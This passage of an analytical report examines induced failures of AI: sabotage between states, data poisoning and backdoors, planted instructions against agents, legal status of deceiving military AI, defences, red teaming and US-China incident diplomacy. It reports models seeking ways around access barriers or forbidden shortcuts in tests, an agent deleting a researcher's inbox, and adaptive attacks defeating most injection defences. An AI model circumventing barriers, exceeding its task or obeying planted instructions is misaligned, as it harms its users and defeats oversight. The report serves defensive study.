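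A state that sabotages a rival's AI to deter it faces a dilemma. A rival that blames a software bug learns nothing about the threat and starts again, while one that finds the saboteur, or thinks it has, may retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues expect covert attacks to cause "minimal diplomatic fallout", and Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power that believed its survival depended on its AI project might react very differently.

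### Harm to the saboteur

A state that sabotages a rival's AI may be harmed by the failure it causes, for example if a sabotaged weapon misfires near a border or a model with damaged safeguards spreads to other computers. The saboteur may also be the only party that knows what went wrong. Warning the rival would help it fix the fault, but would also reveal the sabotage.

Polluting public data puts the saboteur's own AI at risk even more directly. Unlike chaff, which falls to the ground, misleading text can stay on the web for years while other people copy it. De Caro wants the United States to publish such material continuously, but the commercial models in the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal also learn from the web. INSS (2026), a memorandum from an Israeli security institute, warns that governments, armed forces and companies increasingly rely on data and models they do not fully control. Someone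 may reuse a poisoned dataset or copy a poisoned model without knowing where the fault came from.

Civilians also rely on some of the data that military AI uses. The Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that an attacker who wants only to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation. The risk grows as armed forces mix their own data with commercial and public sources. For example, false shipping records meant for a naval intelligence system could also mislead insurers and port authorities.

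The risks can outweigh the benefits even if sabotage usually works. Let s be the probability that it works as intended and B the benefit. Let e be the probability that it makes the system dangerously erratic and H the harm this does to the saboteur. Finally, let d be the probability of escalation and C its cost. Sabotage is worthwhile only if

s × B > e × H + d × C

Suppose sabotage of a frontier training run has a 60% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 units, a 5% chance of causing 50 units of harm through erratic behaviour, and a 10% chance of causing an escalation that does 50 units of harm. The expected benefit is 6 units and the expected harm is 2.5 + 5 = 7.5, so the saboteur should hold back. Now suppose the target is an enemy drone's image classifier in a war that has already begun. Escalation and erratic behaviour might each do only 5 units of harm. With the same probabilities, the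 expected harm falls to 0.75.

These numbers are invented, and someone who considers a rival's superintelligence an existential threat would put B much higher. But they illustrate why one answer can't cover all counter-AI operations. There is a fairly strong case for deceiving a narrow military system during a war, because the attacker can limit the effect and the two sides are already fighting. The case for secretly corrupting a powerful general-purpose model in peacetime is weak, because the effect is hardest to predict and the saboteur has the most to lose.

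### When players attack a rival's AI

No government is known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project, so researchers study the decision through games. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) introduced one called Breakwater. RAND uses it to study when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks, military force or other preventive action to slow each other down, how beliefs about the pace of AI progress affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents its results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they can suggest explanations but not establish how often real governments would attack.

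*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in an earlier RAND exercise about US policy, participants who thought AGI would give a lasting edge to whoever had it first favoured a more aggressive response. To carry it out, the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures and some of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

Players' beliefs matter in other games too. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI.

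*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines that risk using theories of preventive war. A RAND paper on the same subject, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, found that the risk is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his co-authors among the researchers who consider a preventive attack least likely, and Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely.

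If these findings are right, persuading leaders that superintelligence is near and decisive could make an attack more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues for that view, although it aims to prevent a race.

Games about ordinary war include attacks on AI as one option among many. In *Red Kraken*, a game about a Taiwan crisis from the Washington think tank CSIS, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten points of attack in US transport networks. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways. The other five belonged to an "emerging AI layer" and included sensor manipulation and planted instructions. The limit forced players to compare attacks on AI with the alternatives. But half the targets were AI-related by design, so frequent attacks on them would not show that real planners prefer such attacks.

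### Data centres in the Iran war

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) describes data centres, software engineers and civilian technology as both sources of military power in that war and its most vulnerable targets.

These strikes show that a state will bomb commercial computing facilities despite the risk of retaliation. They are weak evidence for MAIM, because the two countries were already at war and a regional cloud facility is not a project to build superintelligence. The advice to build in remote places would not help much here, since many cloud centres have to be near their customers.

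ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), a paper about strikes on commercial cloud infrastructure, examines whether a data centre that supports AI targeting can be a lawful target. Under the law of armed conflict, an object becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A building that runs targeting software could meet this test. But the same servers may hold hospital records and process payments, and the attacker has to weigh the expected harm to civilians from losing those services against the military gain. ICT4Peace concludes that putting military AI in a shared cloud makes civilian infrastructure more likely to become a target and makes the damage from a strike harder to contain.

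### When a countermeasure is an attack

Painting a truck to trick an enemy's AI may not legally count as an attack, although bombing a building clearly does. This matters because the law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to take precautions against harming civilians. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024, International Review of the Red Cross) examines who has these duties when one side tricks the other's AI.

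Most countermeasures are lawful ruses, like smokescreens and thermal camouflage. But if a hacker takes over an armed drone and fires it, the law treats the hacker as the attacker because the hacker controls the weapon. Deceptive inputs and poisoned data are harder to classify because they influence what the weapon does while its owner remains in charge. If the law is unclear, each side could call the other the attacker and deny responsibility for any deaths.

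Kwik proposes to settle this by asking what harm was foreseeable. Suppose soldiers near a busy market make an enemy weapon classify handbags as rifles, so that it fires at shoppers instead of at them. They can foresee the result, so the deception would count as an attack, and the main duty to take precautions would pass to them. Painting the convoy to hide it from a drone does not direct fire at anyone, so it would normally remain a ruse, and the army operating the drone would keep its usual duties. The convoy's crews could still break the law if they used the disguise to kill, because the law forbids killing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian.

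Poisoning is harder to judge by this test. A narrow trigger makes the harm easier to foresee, but a saboteur who corrupts a model in unpredictable ways might claim to have foreseen nothing. The test therefore has to cover what a reasonable person in the saboteur's position would have foreseen, or it would favor the more reckless attack. States have not adopted Kwik's proposed model as law.

The law of armed conflict may not apply at all in peacetime. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* explains that armed conflict triggers this law, but preparing for conflict does not. If a state poisons a model in peacetime and the model kills civilians in a war two years later, the deaths do not bring the poisoning under this law. Human rights law leaves much of the gap open, partly because it has limited force across borders. The article suggests relying on the Martens Clause, which holds that the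 principles of humanity and public conscience still protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. Conti would apply the rules of armed conflict in peacetime as a matter of policy, but a government can drop a policy more easily than a legal duty.

### Whether fear of sabotage makes states more cautious

Fear of counter-AI operations could have the useful side effect of making armed forces slower to rely on AI. A commander who expects an opponent to poison a targeting model has a reason to test the model for longer and keep people trained to work without it. If these operations made a rival lose trust in its AI, as Conti hopes, its forces might become less effective but also less likely to start a war by mistake. Ellison and colleagues recommend that European states limit AI in decisions about the use of force, partly to signal to China that they want to cooperate.

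The US has recently shown little sign of such caution. The Pentagon expanded Maven rapidly in 2026 despite official warnings about counter-AI techniques. The *Homeland Security Newswire* article says similar tools are spreading quickly around the world because armed forces believe they work. Even so, adoption might have been faster without the warnings.

Fear may also make governments less cautious. A government that worries about falling behind can decide that a vulnerable system is better than none, and one that expects sabotage may hide its projects from the inspectors who could reassure its rivals. Caution is more likely where commanders can see how a failure would harm their own side, as they could after the Patriot accidents of 2003. A victim that mistakes secret sabotage for an ordinary bug learns nothing about the threat from adversaries, although it may still improve its testing.

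## What can make induced failures rarer and less harmful

Defenders can aim for robustness, resilience or restraint. A system is robust if attacks on it fail, and resilient if attacks that succeed do little harm. Restraint means that opponents choose not to attack. The expected harm in a year is roughly

number of attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per success

so halving all three would cut it to an eighth. A defender who can do little about one of these numbers can still work on the others.

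### Training on hostile examples

The usual way to make a model more robust is to attack it during training. In adversarial training, developers first search, as an evasion attacker would, for the change δ within the limit ε that makes the model's error L as large as possible. They then adjust the model to reduce that worst error, so they minimise the average of

max L(x + δ, y), over all δ within ε

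Training with this search requires much more computing. If the search takes ten steps per input, and each step uses as much computing as an ordinary training step, the whole run needs about 11 times as much.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a program can recognise trucks by their surface texture, which gives the right answer 99% of the time, or by their outline, which gives it 90% of the time. Paint can reverse the texture clue but can't change the outline. After ordinary training the program relies on texture, so it is right about 99% of plain trucks and 1% of painted ones. After adversarial training it relies on the outline and is right about 90% of both. If opponents paint a share f of the trucks, the texture program's accuracy is

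0.99 × (1 − f) + 0.01 × f

which falls below 90% only when f exceeds about 9%. In peacetime the hardened program would make more mistakes than the one it replaced.

The National Academies committee that advised the US Air Force in 2023 found that performance often falls as robustness improves, and that nobody understood this trade-off well even on standard test data. It asked the air force to fund research measuring the trade-off under operational conditions. It also suggested considering "battle reserve" models, presumably versions the air force would hold back until a war. In the truck example, an army could keep the hardened program in reserve and accept its extra mistakes only when it expected the enemy to use paint.

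The committee also found that defences trained on known attacks do not work against new ones, as later happened with the Go programs. Too much of this training may even help an opponent, who could probe the model to learn which attacks its developers had prepared for.

Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee instead. Suppose a program cuts a picture 200 columns wide into 200 overlapping strips, each 20 columns wide and starting one column after the last. (Strips that reach the right edge continue at the left.) The program classifies each strip separately and takes a vote. A patch 31 columns wide can touch only 31 + 20 − 1 = 50 strips. If "truck" would win by 151 votes to 49 without the patch, the patch can at most narrow the result to 101 to 99, so "truck" still wins whatever pattern the opponent prints.

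This guarantee covers patterns that nobody has invented yet, but not a wider patch or a second one. The program also has to make 200 classifications per picture, each from a tenth of the image. The committee thought such guarantees apply only in restrictive cases, tend to lower performance and often need an excessive amount of computing, though it cited work on image classifiers that had reduced these drawbacks.

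### Combining sensors

RAND recommended mixing kinds of sensor in 2022, because one trick seldom fools them all. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a camera detects 90% of vehicles and raises false alarms in 2% of empty scenes, while a radar detects 80% and raises false alarms in 5%. If their ordinary errors are independent, the two possible rules give these results:

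| Result | Report if either sensor detects a vehicle | Report only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles detected, no attack | 98% | 72% |
| False alarms, no attack | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Vehicles detected when paint hides them from the camera | 80% | 0% |
| False alarms when a decoy fools the camera | 100% | 5% |

Whether a system should report anything that either sensor detects, or only what both detect, depends on its use. An army searching for hidden vehicles should report anything either sensor detects and accept more false alarms, while an army about to fire should require both and accept more missed targets. The National Academies committee likewise advised tuning a system to its mission, since targeting needs few false detections and surveillance needs few misses. Combining sensors helps less if one attack can fool both, just as one attack can often fool several language models that read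 the same text.

### Tracking where data comes from

The main protection against poisoning is knowing who produced each piece of data and who has handled it since. An organisation can compute a digital fingerprint of every file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and check it before each use. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the organisation recorded the fingerprint, but not that the file was clean to begin with. Fingerprinting also wouldn't have stopped the planted instruction in Amazon's coding assistant, because Amazon's own release system put the text into the official update.

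US agencies have mainly issued advice on preventing induced failures. In May 2025 the NSA (2025) and its partners published guidance on securing data for AI. The dangers it covers are the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift (a gradual change in the data a system receives), according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. Guidance from March 2026 also covers models, software, hardware and outside services, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. It tells buyers to require an "AI Bill of Materials", an inventory of what went into a system, as TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* explains.

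Strict tracking reduces performance because it leaves a developer with less data. A language model trained only on text of known origin would lose much of the public web. The National Academies committee described a similar tradeoff for military systems. If the air force keeps training data apart from its operational networks, an attack on one is less likely to reach the other, but the air force can't quickly retrain a model on yesterday's sensor data. Fast retraining is also risky, because an opponent may have planted some of that data for the model to learn from.

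### Defences for language models

Researchers have published many add-on defences for language models, such as filters that look for planted instructions. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence, it got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

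The inventors had mainly tested their defences against existing attacks, which were not designed with those defences in mind. An opponent who knows the defence can look for weaknesses in it. The defences still have some value, because a real attacker may not know which one a target uses, may have few tries, and may set off an alarm while practising. But a low attack success rate in a paper is weak evidence of safety unless the testers tried hard to beat that particular defence.

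Newer models have improved, though not all of them. Even the 2.0% success rate of attackers who had 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 adds up. If an agent met 50 independent campaigns of that kind, the probability that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

so an operator who expects many attacks still has to plan for successful ones.

### Testing against a thinking opponent

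Developers usually test a model on hold-out data, which are examples similar to the training data but not used in training. If a program misclassifies 200 of 10,000 hold-out pictures, its error rate is 2%, plus or minus about 0.3 percentage points, and testing on more pictures would make the estimate more precise. The estimate is valid as long as the pictures the program processes in use resemble those in the test.

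A red team is a group that plays the attacker. Its results can't be given a margin of error, because they depend on the team's skill, its knowledge of the system and the time it has. A successful attack shows that a weakness is real, but if the team fails, a better one might still succeed, even if the first team ran the same attacks ten thousand times. A useful report therefore includes what the team knew, how long it tried and how often it succeeded.

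Hold-out tests can catch poisoning that makes a model worse overall but not a backdoor, and the National Academies committee considered it impossible in practice to test every trigger. It therefore recommended that testers make the model fail on purpose, as if someone had used a backdoor, and check whether a separate monitor notices. This shows whether the operators would find out in time, even if the testers don't know the real trigger.

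The committee wanted red teams to work through two situations. In one, the opponent never breaks into a network and relies on camouflage, concealment and denial. In the other, the opponent tries to break in first and then attacks the AI. It also advised testers to separate attacks that a capable state could carry out from those that work only in a laboratory.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tries to make such testing routine. It aims to build a red team that can serve as a model for others, with the tools and skills to attack AI-enabled military systems, such as autonomous vehicles and aircraft, in realistic conditions. DARPA has reason to keep the detailed findings secret, because a list of successful attacks would help an opponent.

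A US directive already requires tests that include "potential adversary action", but only for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. Maven, one of the most widely used military AI systems, is software of this kind, so the directive does not cover it.

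### Falling back on manual procedures

RAND advises governments to prepare recovery plans and fallback options for military AI, nuclear command and critical infrastructure. The simplest fallback is for people to do the work themselves, but they can do that only if they have practised. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who keep deferring to AI recommendations may lose the ability to make complex assessments alone.

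Rehearsed fallback takes time and staff, and can take a lot of both. One army corps reportedly used Maven to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell with 20 people. If so, the same 20 people without Maven would produce about 1% as much. Keeping 200 trained people would preserve 10% of the output, but would mean employing 180 more people. If all 200 practised one day a month in a working year of 240 days, practice would also take up the time of ten full-time staff.

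Most commanders don't need a complete manual replacement for an AI system, and few would pay for one. A unit can decide in advance which tasks it can't do without, such as telling friendly forces from enemy ones, and practise only those without the AI. The practice also helps while the AI is working, because staff who can do a task themselves are more likely to notice when the AI gets it wrong.

Mere suspicion of tampering can also push a headquarters into slower manual work, which may be what the opponent wants. Commanders therefore need a rule for how much evidence justifies the switch, and a quick way to test the software and switch back.

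### Limits on what a system may do alone

An operator can reduce the harm from a hijacked agent by limiting what the agent can do. An agent that can draft emails but not send them can't leak files by email, even if it follows a planted instruction. Capping how many actions an agent can take without approval also limits the harm. If the AI agent that emptied a researcher's inbox had needed a person's approval for every deletion after the first 20, it could have deleted only 20 messages on its own.

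These limits hold even if the attack is new, because they are outside the model. They also make the agent less convenient to use. If the agent asks for approval 200 times a day, its user may start to approve everything without reading it, and the approval requirement then no longer restricts what the agent does.

The National Academies committee described watchdog systems that compare an AI system's output with preset limits and take over if it goes outside them. A watchdog could stop a drone from leaving its patrol area. It would not help with the painted convoy, because "farm machinery" is a normal output. Watchdogs are better at catching wild errors than plausible ones, which are the kind a careful attacker will try to cause.

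Before an army uses force, it can also require confirmation from information that did not pass through the same software. Rereading the system's own summary does not count as confirmation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, and that one named person be accountable for each engagement. They also explain that such reviews can fail because the software combines many steps of analysis into one recommendation, time is short, and people tend to accept a result that fits what they expected. The reviewer also sees only the options the software selected.

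Real confirmation takes time, and mobile targets leave. Suppose half of them have gone within 30 minutes. A check that takes 20 minutes then loses

1 − 0.5^(20/30) ≈ 0.37, or 37%

of the targets. An army that is losing a war will be tempted to skip the check. The case for keeping it is strongest where a mistake would be hardest to undo, such as a strike near a neutral country's ships.

### What US law now requires

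Section 6601 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI. The text in AGORA describes the duty as defending AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries", but the required contents are broad enough to cover sabotage. The guidance must identify vulnerabilities and weak points in the supply chain, and set out ways to detect attacks, respond to them and recover. The NSA may work with companies and researchers who volunteer, and may provide computing resources for the purpose.

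The section requires the NSA to publish the guidance but sets no deadline. As of late November 2026, the NSA does not appear to have released it publicly. That doesn't prove a delay, because the law lets the NSA issue the guidance in classified form and decide who receives it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises other parts of the act, which deal with the Pentagon's own systems. The Pentagon must adopt a security policy for all the AI it uses, covering dangers such as data poisoning and unauthorised access, and create a team to set standards for testing models. It may not abolish certain red teams without first giving Congress a certification. It also may not use AI from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea without a waiver. The testing standards could fill the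 gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe if the Pentagon applies them to decision-support systems.

The NSA has issued other advice in the meantime, apparently not under section 6601. In April 2026 it joined Australia's cyber security agency and others in issuing guidance on AI agents, and on 16 October the NSA (2026) joined NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing practices for handling AI incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says these practices include giving agents the least access they need, building ways to stop them quickly, and holding drills. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to often find and exploit gaps in their controls.

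The October practices define a control incident as significant "uninstructed" action by an agent. An agent that obeys a planted instruction or a backdoor counts as instructed, so an induced failure is not in itself a control incident. The distinction makes sense for analysis afterwards but is hard to apply during an emergency, because an operator who sees an agent copying files doesn't yet know whether anyone told it to. In either case, the first response should be to cut off the agent's access.

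### Red lines and channels between rivals

Whether opponents hold back depends on what they expect to gain and lose from an attack. Resilience helps deter them by reducing what an attack can achieve. On the diplomatic side, RAND recommends that governments set clear red lines, decide on their responses in advance, and keep communication channels open with competitors and adversaries. It also recommends that they share information with allies about threats, incidents and new techniques, and review significant incidents to establish their causes and their effects on relations between states.

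Red lines are easiest to respect when both sides know what they are. A state could announce that it would treat any interference with its nuclear warning systems as extremely serious. But if those systems share satellites or software with conventional forces, an opponent may interfere with them without knowing it, and the state may not want to reveal what is shared. After an attack, a joint review with the rival would build more trust than a national one, but it would also teach the rival how the attack worked.

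Channels matter because a failing system rarely shows who caused the failure. In the earlier example of the ship-tracking service, the wary government put the probability of an attack at 63%, and a simple denial left it there. Suppose the rival is the only possible attacker, and it hands over records showing that its own screens displayed the same nonexistent warships. Suppose also that an innocent rival would do this 60% of the time and a guilty one, which would have to forge the records, 20% of the time. The probability of an attack becomes

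(0.63 × 0.2) / (0.63 × 0.2 + 0.37 × 0.6) ≈ 0.36, or 36%

which is below the 50% threshold for retaliation in that example. The channel helps only because it carries something that a guilty state would find hard to produce.

### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel. It is meant to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The next round of talks was due on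 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

The United States and China have agreed on the channel, but there is no public sign that it is working. As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each country first needs a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

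Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to require it have stalled in Congress. A White House task force is designing ways to report incidents but can't make companies use them. China's government has far more authority over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety.

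It is also unclear whether the channel would cover induced failures. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by VOA, divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. An attack on an AI system can look like an accident at first. The victim may also keep quiet about it, because warning the rival would reveal a weakness and, if the rival was responsible, confirm that the attack had worked. Governments are therefore more likely to use the channel for a runaway commercial agent than for a deceived military one.

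### Why agreements are hard to verify

An agreement between states not to attack each other's AI would be much harder to check than one on missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but a counter-AI operation may need only a few skilled people, ordinary computers and a model similar to the target. The attack itself may be a short piece of text in a file. A state that tests its own systems needs the same people and tools, so an inspector who found them could hardly tell whether they were for attack or testing.

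Violations are also hard to prove, because attacks are hard to tell from malfunctions and the most convincing evidence may be details of the system that the victim wants to keep secret. Closer inspection would also reveal secrets, because inspectors who examine a military model well enough to confirm that nobody has tampered with it would learn how to deceive it.

A promise about how states use their own AI has a similar problem. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control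 but named no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report Volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would have to settle whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Even then, a single software setting may be all that separates a weapon that waits for approval from one that doesn't, and its owner could change that setting after the inspectors left.

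A pledge that nobody can verify may still hold if breaking it would hurt the state that broke it. Unless a government is planning a nuclear first strike, it has little to gain from making a nuclear rival doubt the rival's own warning systems. A pledge to leave those systems alone is therefore more likely to hold than a pledge not to deceive tank-detection software, which a state would gain most from deceiving on the day a war began.

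## Whether alignment research assumes a benign environment

The defences described above are work for security engineers, commanders and diplomats. Critics say alignment researchers underrate the risk of induced failure because, when they check whether a system pursues the intended goals, they assume a benign environment with no hostile state that wants it to fail.

### Who makes the charge

No single author appears to make the whole charge. It combines complaints that safety engineers, computer scientists and strategists have made separately.

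*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two approaches. Traditional safety engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it, which for a self-driving car means particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Frontier AI researchers usually study "upstream" safety, which concerns a model apart from any particular use, such as whether it can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. In war, a system's surroundings include the enemy, so a purely upstream test leaves the enemy out.

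In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. But they focus mainly on people who misuse models, and they think their argument applies less strongly to hostile inputs such as planted instructions. RAND found that strategists, too, have paid little attention to attacks on AI.

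None of this shows that alignment researchers underestimate induced failure, since specialists can leave a danger to others without thinking it is minor. Showing that they do underestimate it would take evidence about what they test and how people use the results.

### What the early agendas left out

The early research agendas give the charge some support. In 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, divided the technical work into designing agents that reliably pursue a goal, making those agents tolerate their designers' errors, and specifying the right goal. None of these concerns an outsider who wants the agent to fail.

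*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016, was about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its main example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because its designers had rewarded it only for cleaning. The paper mentioned that a learned reward function can be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, but the concern there was that the agent itself would exploit the weakness. It listed malicious attacks on learning systems as a related topic, alongside privacy and fairness.

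In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind defined the alignment problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. This definition involves a user and an agent but no third party.

Alignment researchers had good reasons to start by assuming a benign environment. A robot that breaks vases when nobody is interfering isn't ready to be tested against saboteurs, and security researchers were already studying attacks on machine learning. But alignment researchers could keep making the assumption out of habit after it stops being useful.

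### How attackers entered the research

Alignment researchers gave attackers some attention even in those years. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 paper by Leike and other DeepMind researchers, introduced a set of simple computer games for testing whether agents behave safely. In one game, the agent chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a reward. Depending on the room, the reward is placed by a friend, by an enemy or at random. The enemy predicts the agent's choice and puts the reward in the other box. Always picking the same box works well with the friend and badly with the enemy, so the agent has to learn which room it is in.

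*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, gave attacks much more weight. It named four areas of research: robustness, including resistance to hostile inputs; monitoring, including the search for backdoors; alignment; and the safety of the wider systems around a model. If "alignment research" means AI safety research in general, the paper is evidence against the charge that it assumes a benign environment. In the narrower sense, the paper is evidence of a division of labour, because it lists alignment separately from robustness.

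In *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* (2023), Carlini and colleagues asked whether a model trained to be helpful and harmless stays that way when a user constructs the worst possible input. The automatic text attacks that existed at the time mostly failed, which could mean that the models were robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers built test cases in which an exhaustive search had already found an input that worked. The attacks missed most of these inputs too, so their failure was not evidence that the models were robust.

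Models that also accepted pictures were much easier to attack, and small changes to a picture made them produce abusive text. Carlini and colleagues predicted that better attacks would do the same with text alone. About a month later, Andy Zou and colleagues published an automatic method that did, and some of the text it found also worked on commercial chatbots.

Some safety research also treats the model itself as the possible adversary.

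### What developers test in 2026

A system card is a developer's public report on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on robustness and alignment.

Most of the alignment tests involve no attacker, so they measure what a model does when nobody is pushing it to misbehave. In one, testers check whether the model looks for a way around a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, looked for one in 64% of runs, and Astra did in 19%. In another, the model gets hacking exercises that it can almost never solve, and a forbidden shortcut is available. Sol made a substantial attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never tried.

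The robustness chapter covers attackers. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks that used planted instructions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions. That resistance rate is higher than Gray Swan's results imply, partly because it counts single attempts. OpenAI had also trained Astra against the type of automated attacker used in the test, and an opponent would use other methods.

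OpenAI also tested "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and read their users' email. In each of 100 runs, an agent received 500 simulated emails, 166 of them hostile. No attack succeeded. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% per run, at 95% confidence.

The two chapters overlap. OpenAI includes resistance to planted instructions in what it calls alignment values training. One alignment test gives the model a browsing task and a message board full of instructions to, for example, disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If an agent followed such instructions outside a test, that would be a successful instruction injection attack.

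The card covers some kinds of adversary much better than others:

| Who causes the harm, and how | Tests that OpenAI reports for Astra |
|---|---|
| A user who wants forbidden help | Many, including tests by four outside companies |
| An outsider who plants instructions for someone else's agent | Several, including Gray Swan's |
| The model itself, by exceeding its task | Most of the alignment chapter |
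| A state that poisons the training data or plants a backdoor | None apparent |
| A state that wants a particular customer's system to fail at a chosen time | None apparent |

The card does mention states, as possible users who might want help with biological or chemical weapons. For harm through hacking, OpenAI designed its safeguards around the dangers that a malicious person could use Astra to attack others, or that Astra could take a harmful action nobody authorised. A state that sabotages someone else's Astra agent doesn't fit either description well.

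This gap is only weak evidence about what OpenAI does in private, because the public account of its safeguards summarises an internal report and omits details that could help attackers. OpenAI also encrypts Astra's files and restricts access to them, which makes theft and tampering harder.

Anthropic separates the subjects in a similar way. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered planted instructions in a chapter on agentic safety, just before the alignment chapter. The tests included attackers who adapt to the model and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic again tested malicious use and planted instructions under agentic safety, and assessed alignment through an automated audit of the model's behaviour. The division isn't complete here either, because Anthropic counted "misuse robustness" among its alignment measures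 for Claude Sonnet 5.

In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported the strongest hacking abilities of any models it had released. Those results show how well the models can attack software, not how well they withstand attacks.

### Hostile users and hostile states

Hostile users and hostile states may use the same tricks, but a user needs an account, which the developer can watch and close. OpenAI, for example, restricts or bans accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. When a state plants an instruction in a document, the agent that misbehaves is running on the victim's account, so closing that account would punish the victim and leave the state free to try again.

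A state can also recruit an insider, tamper with a supplier's product or practise for months. OpenAI found that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give forbidden help, took about 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this would cost $400,000, which many states could easily afford. But OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which a state would have to steal.

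Hostile users and hostile states also often want different things. A successful jailbreak gives the person using the model the help they wanted and may harm others, whereas an induced failure harms the person using the model. Jailbreak tests therefore reward refusal, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score even though it would be useless to a military headquarters.

An opponent could exploit an AI's safeguards by provoking refusals. Suppose an AI agent summarises captured documents for an intelligence service, and its safeguards stop it when it finds instructions for making a nerve agent. The enemy could add such instructions to its ordinary supply records so that the AI can't process those records. In OpenAI's tests for needless refusals, Astra answered 97.8% of harmless biology requests and Sol answered 98.9%. But these tests don't measure how often an opponent could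 provoke a refusal.

### The model and the system around it

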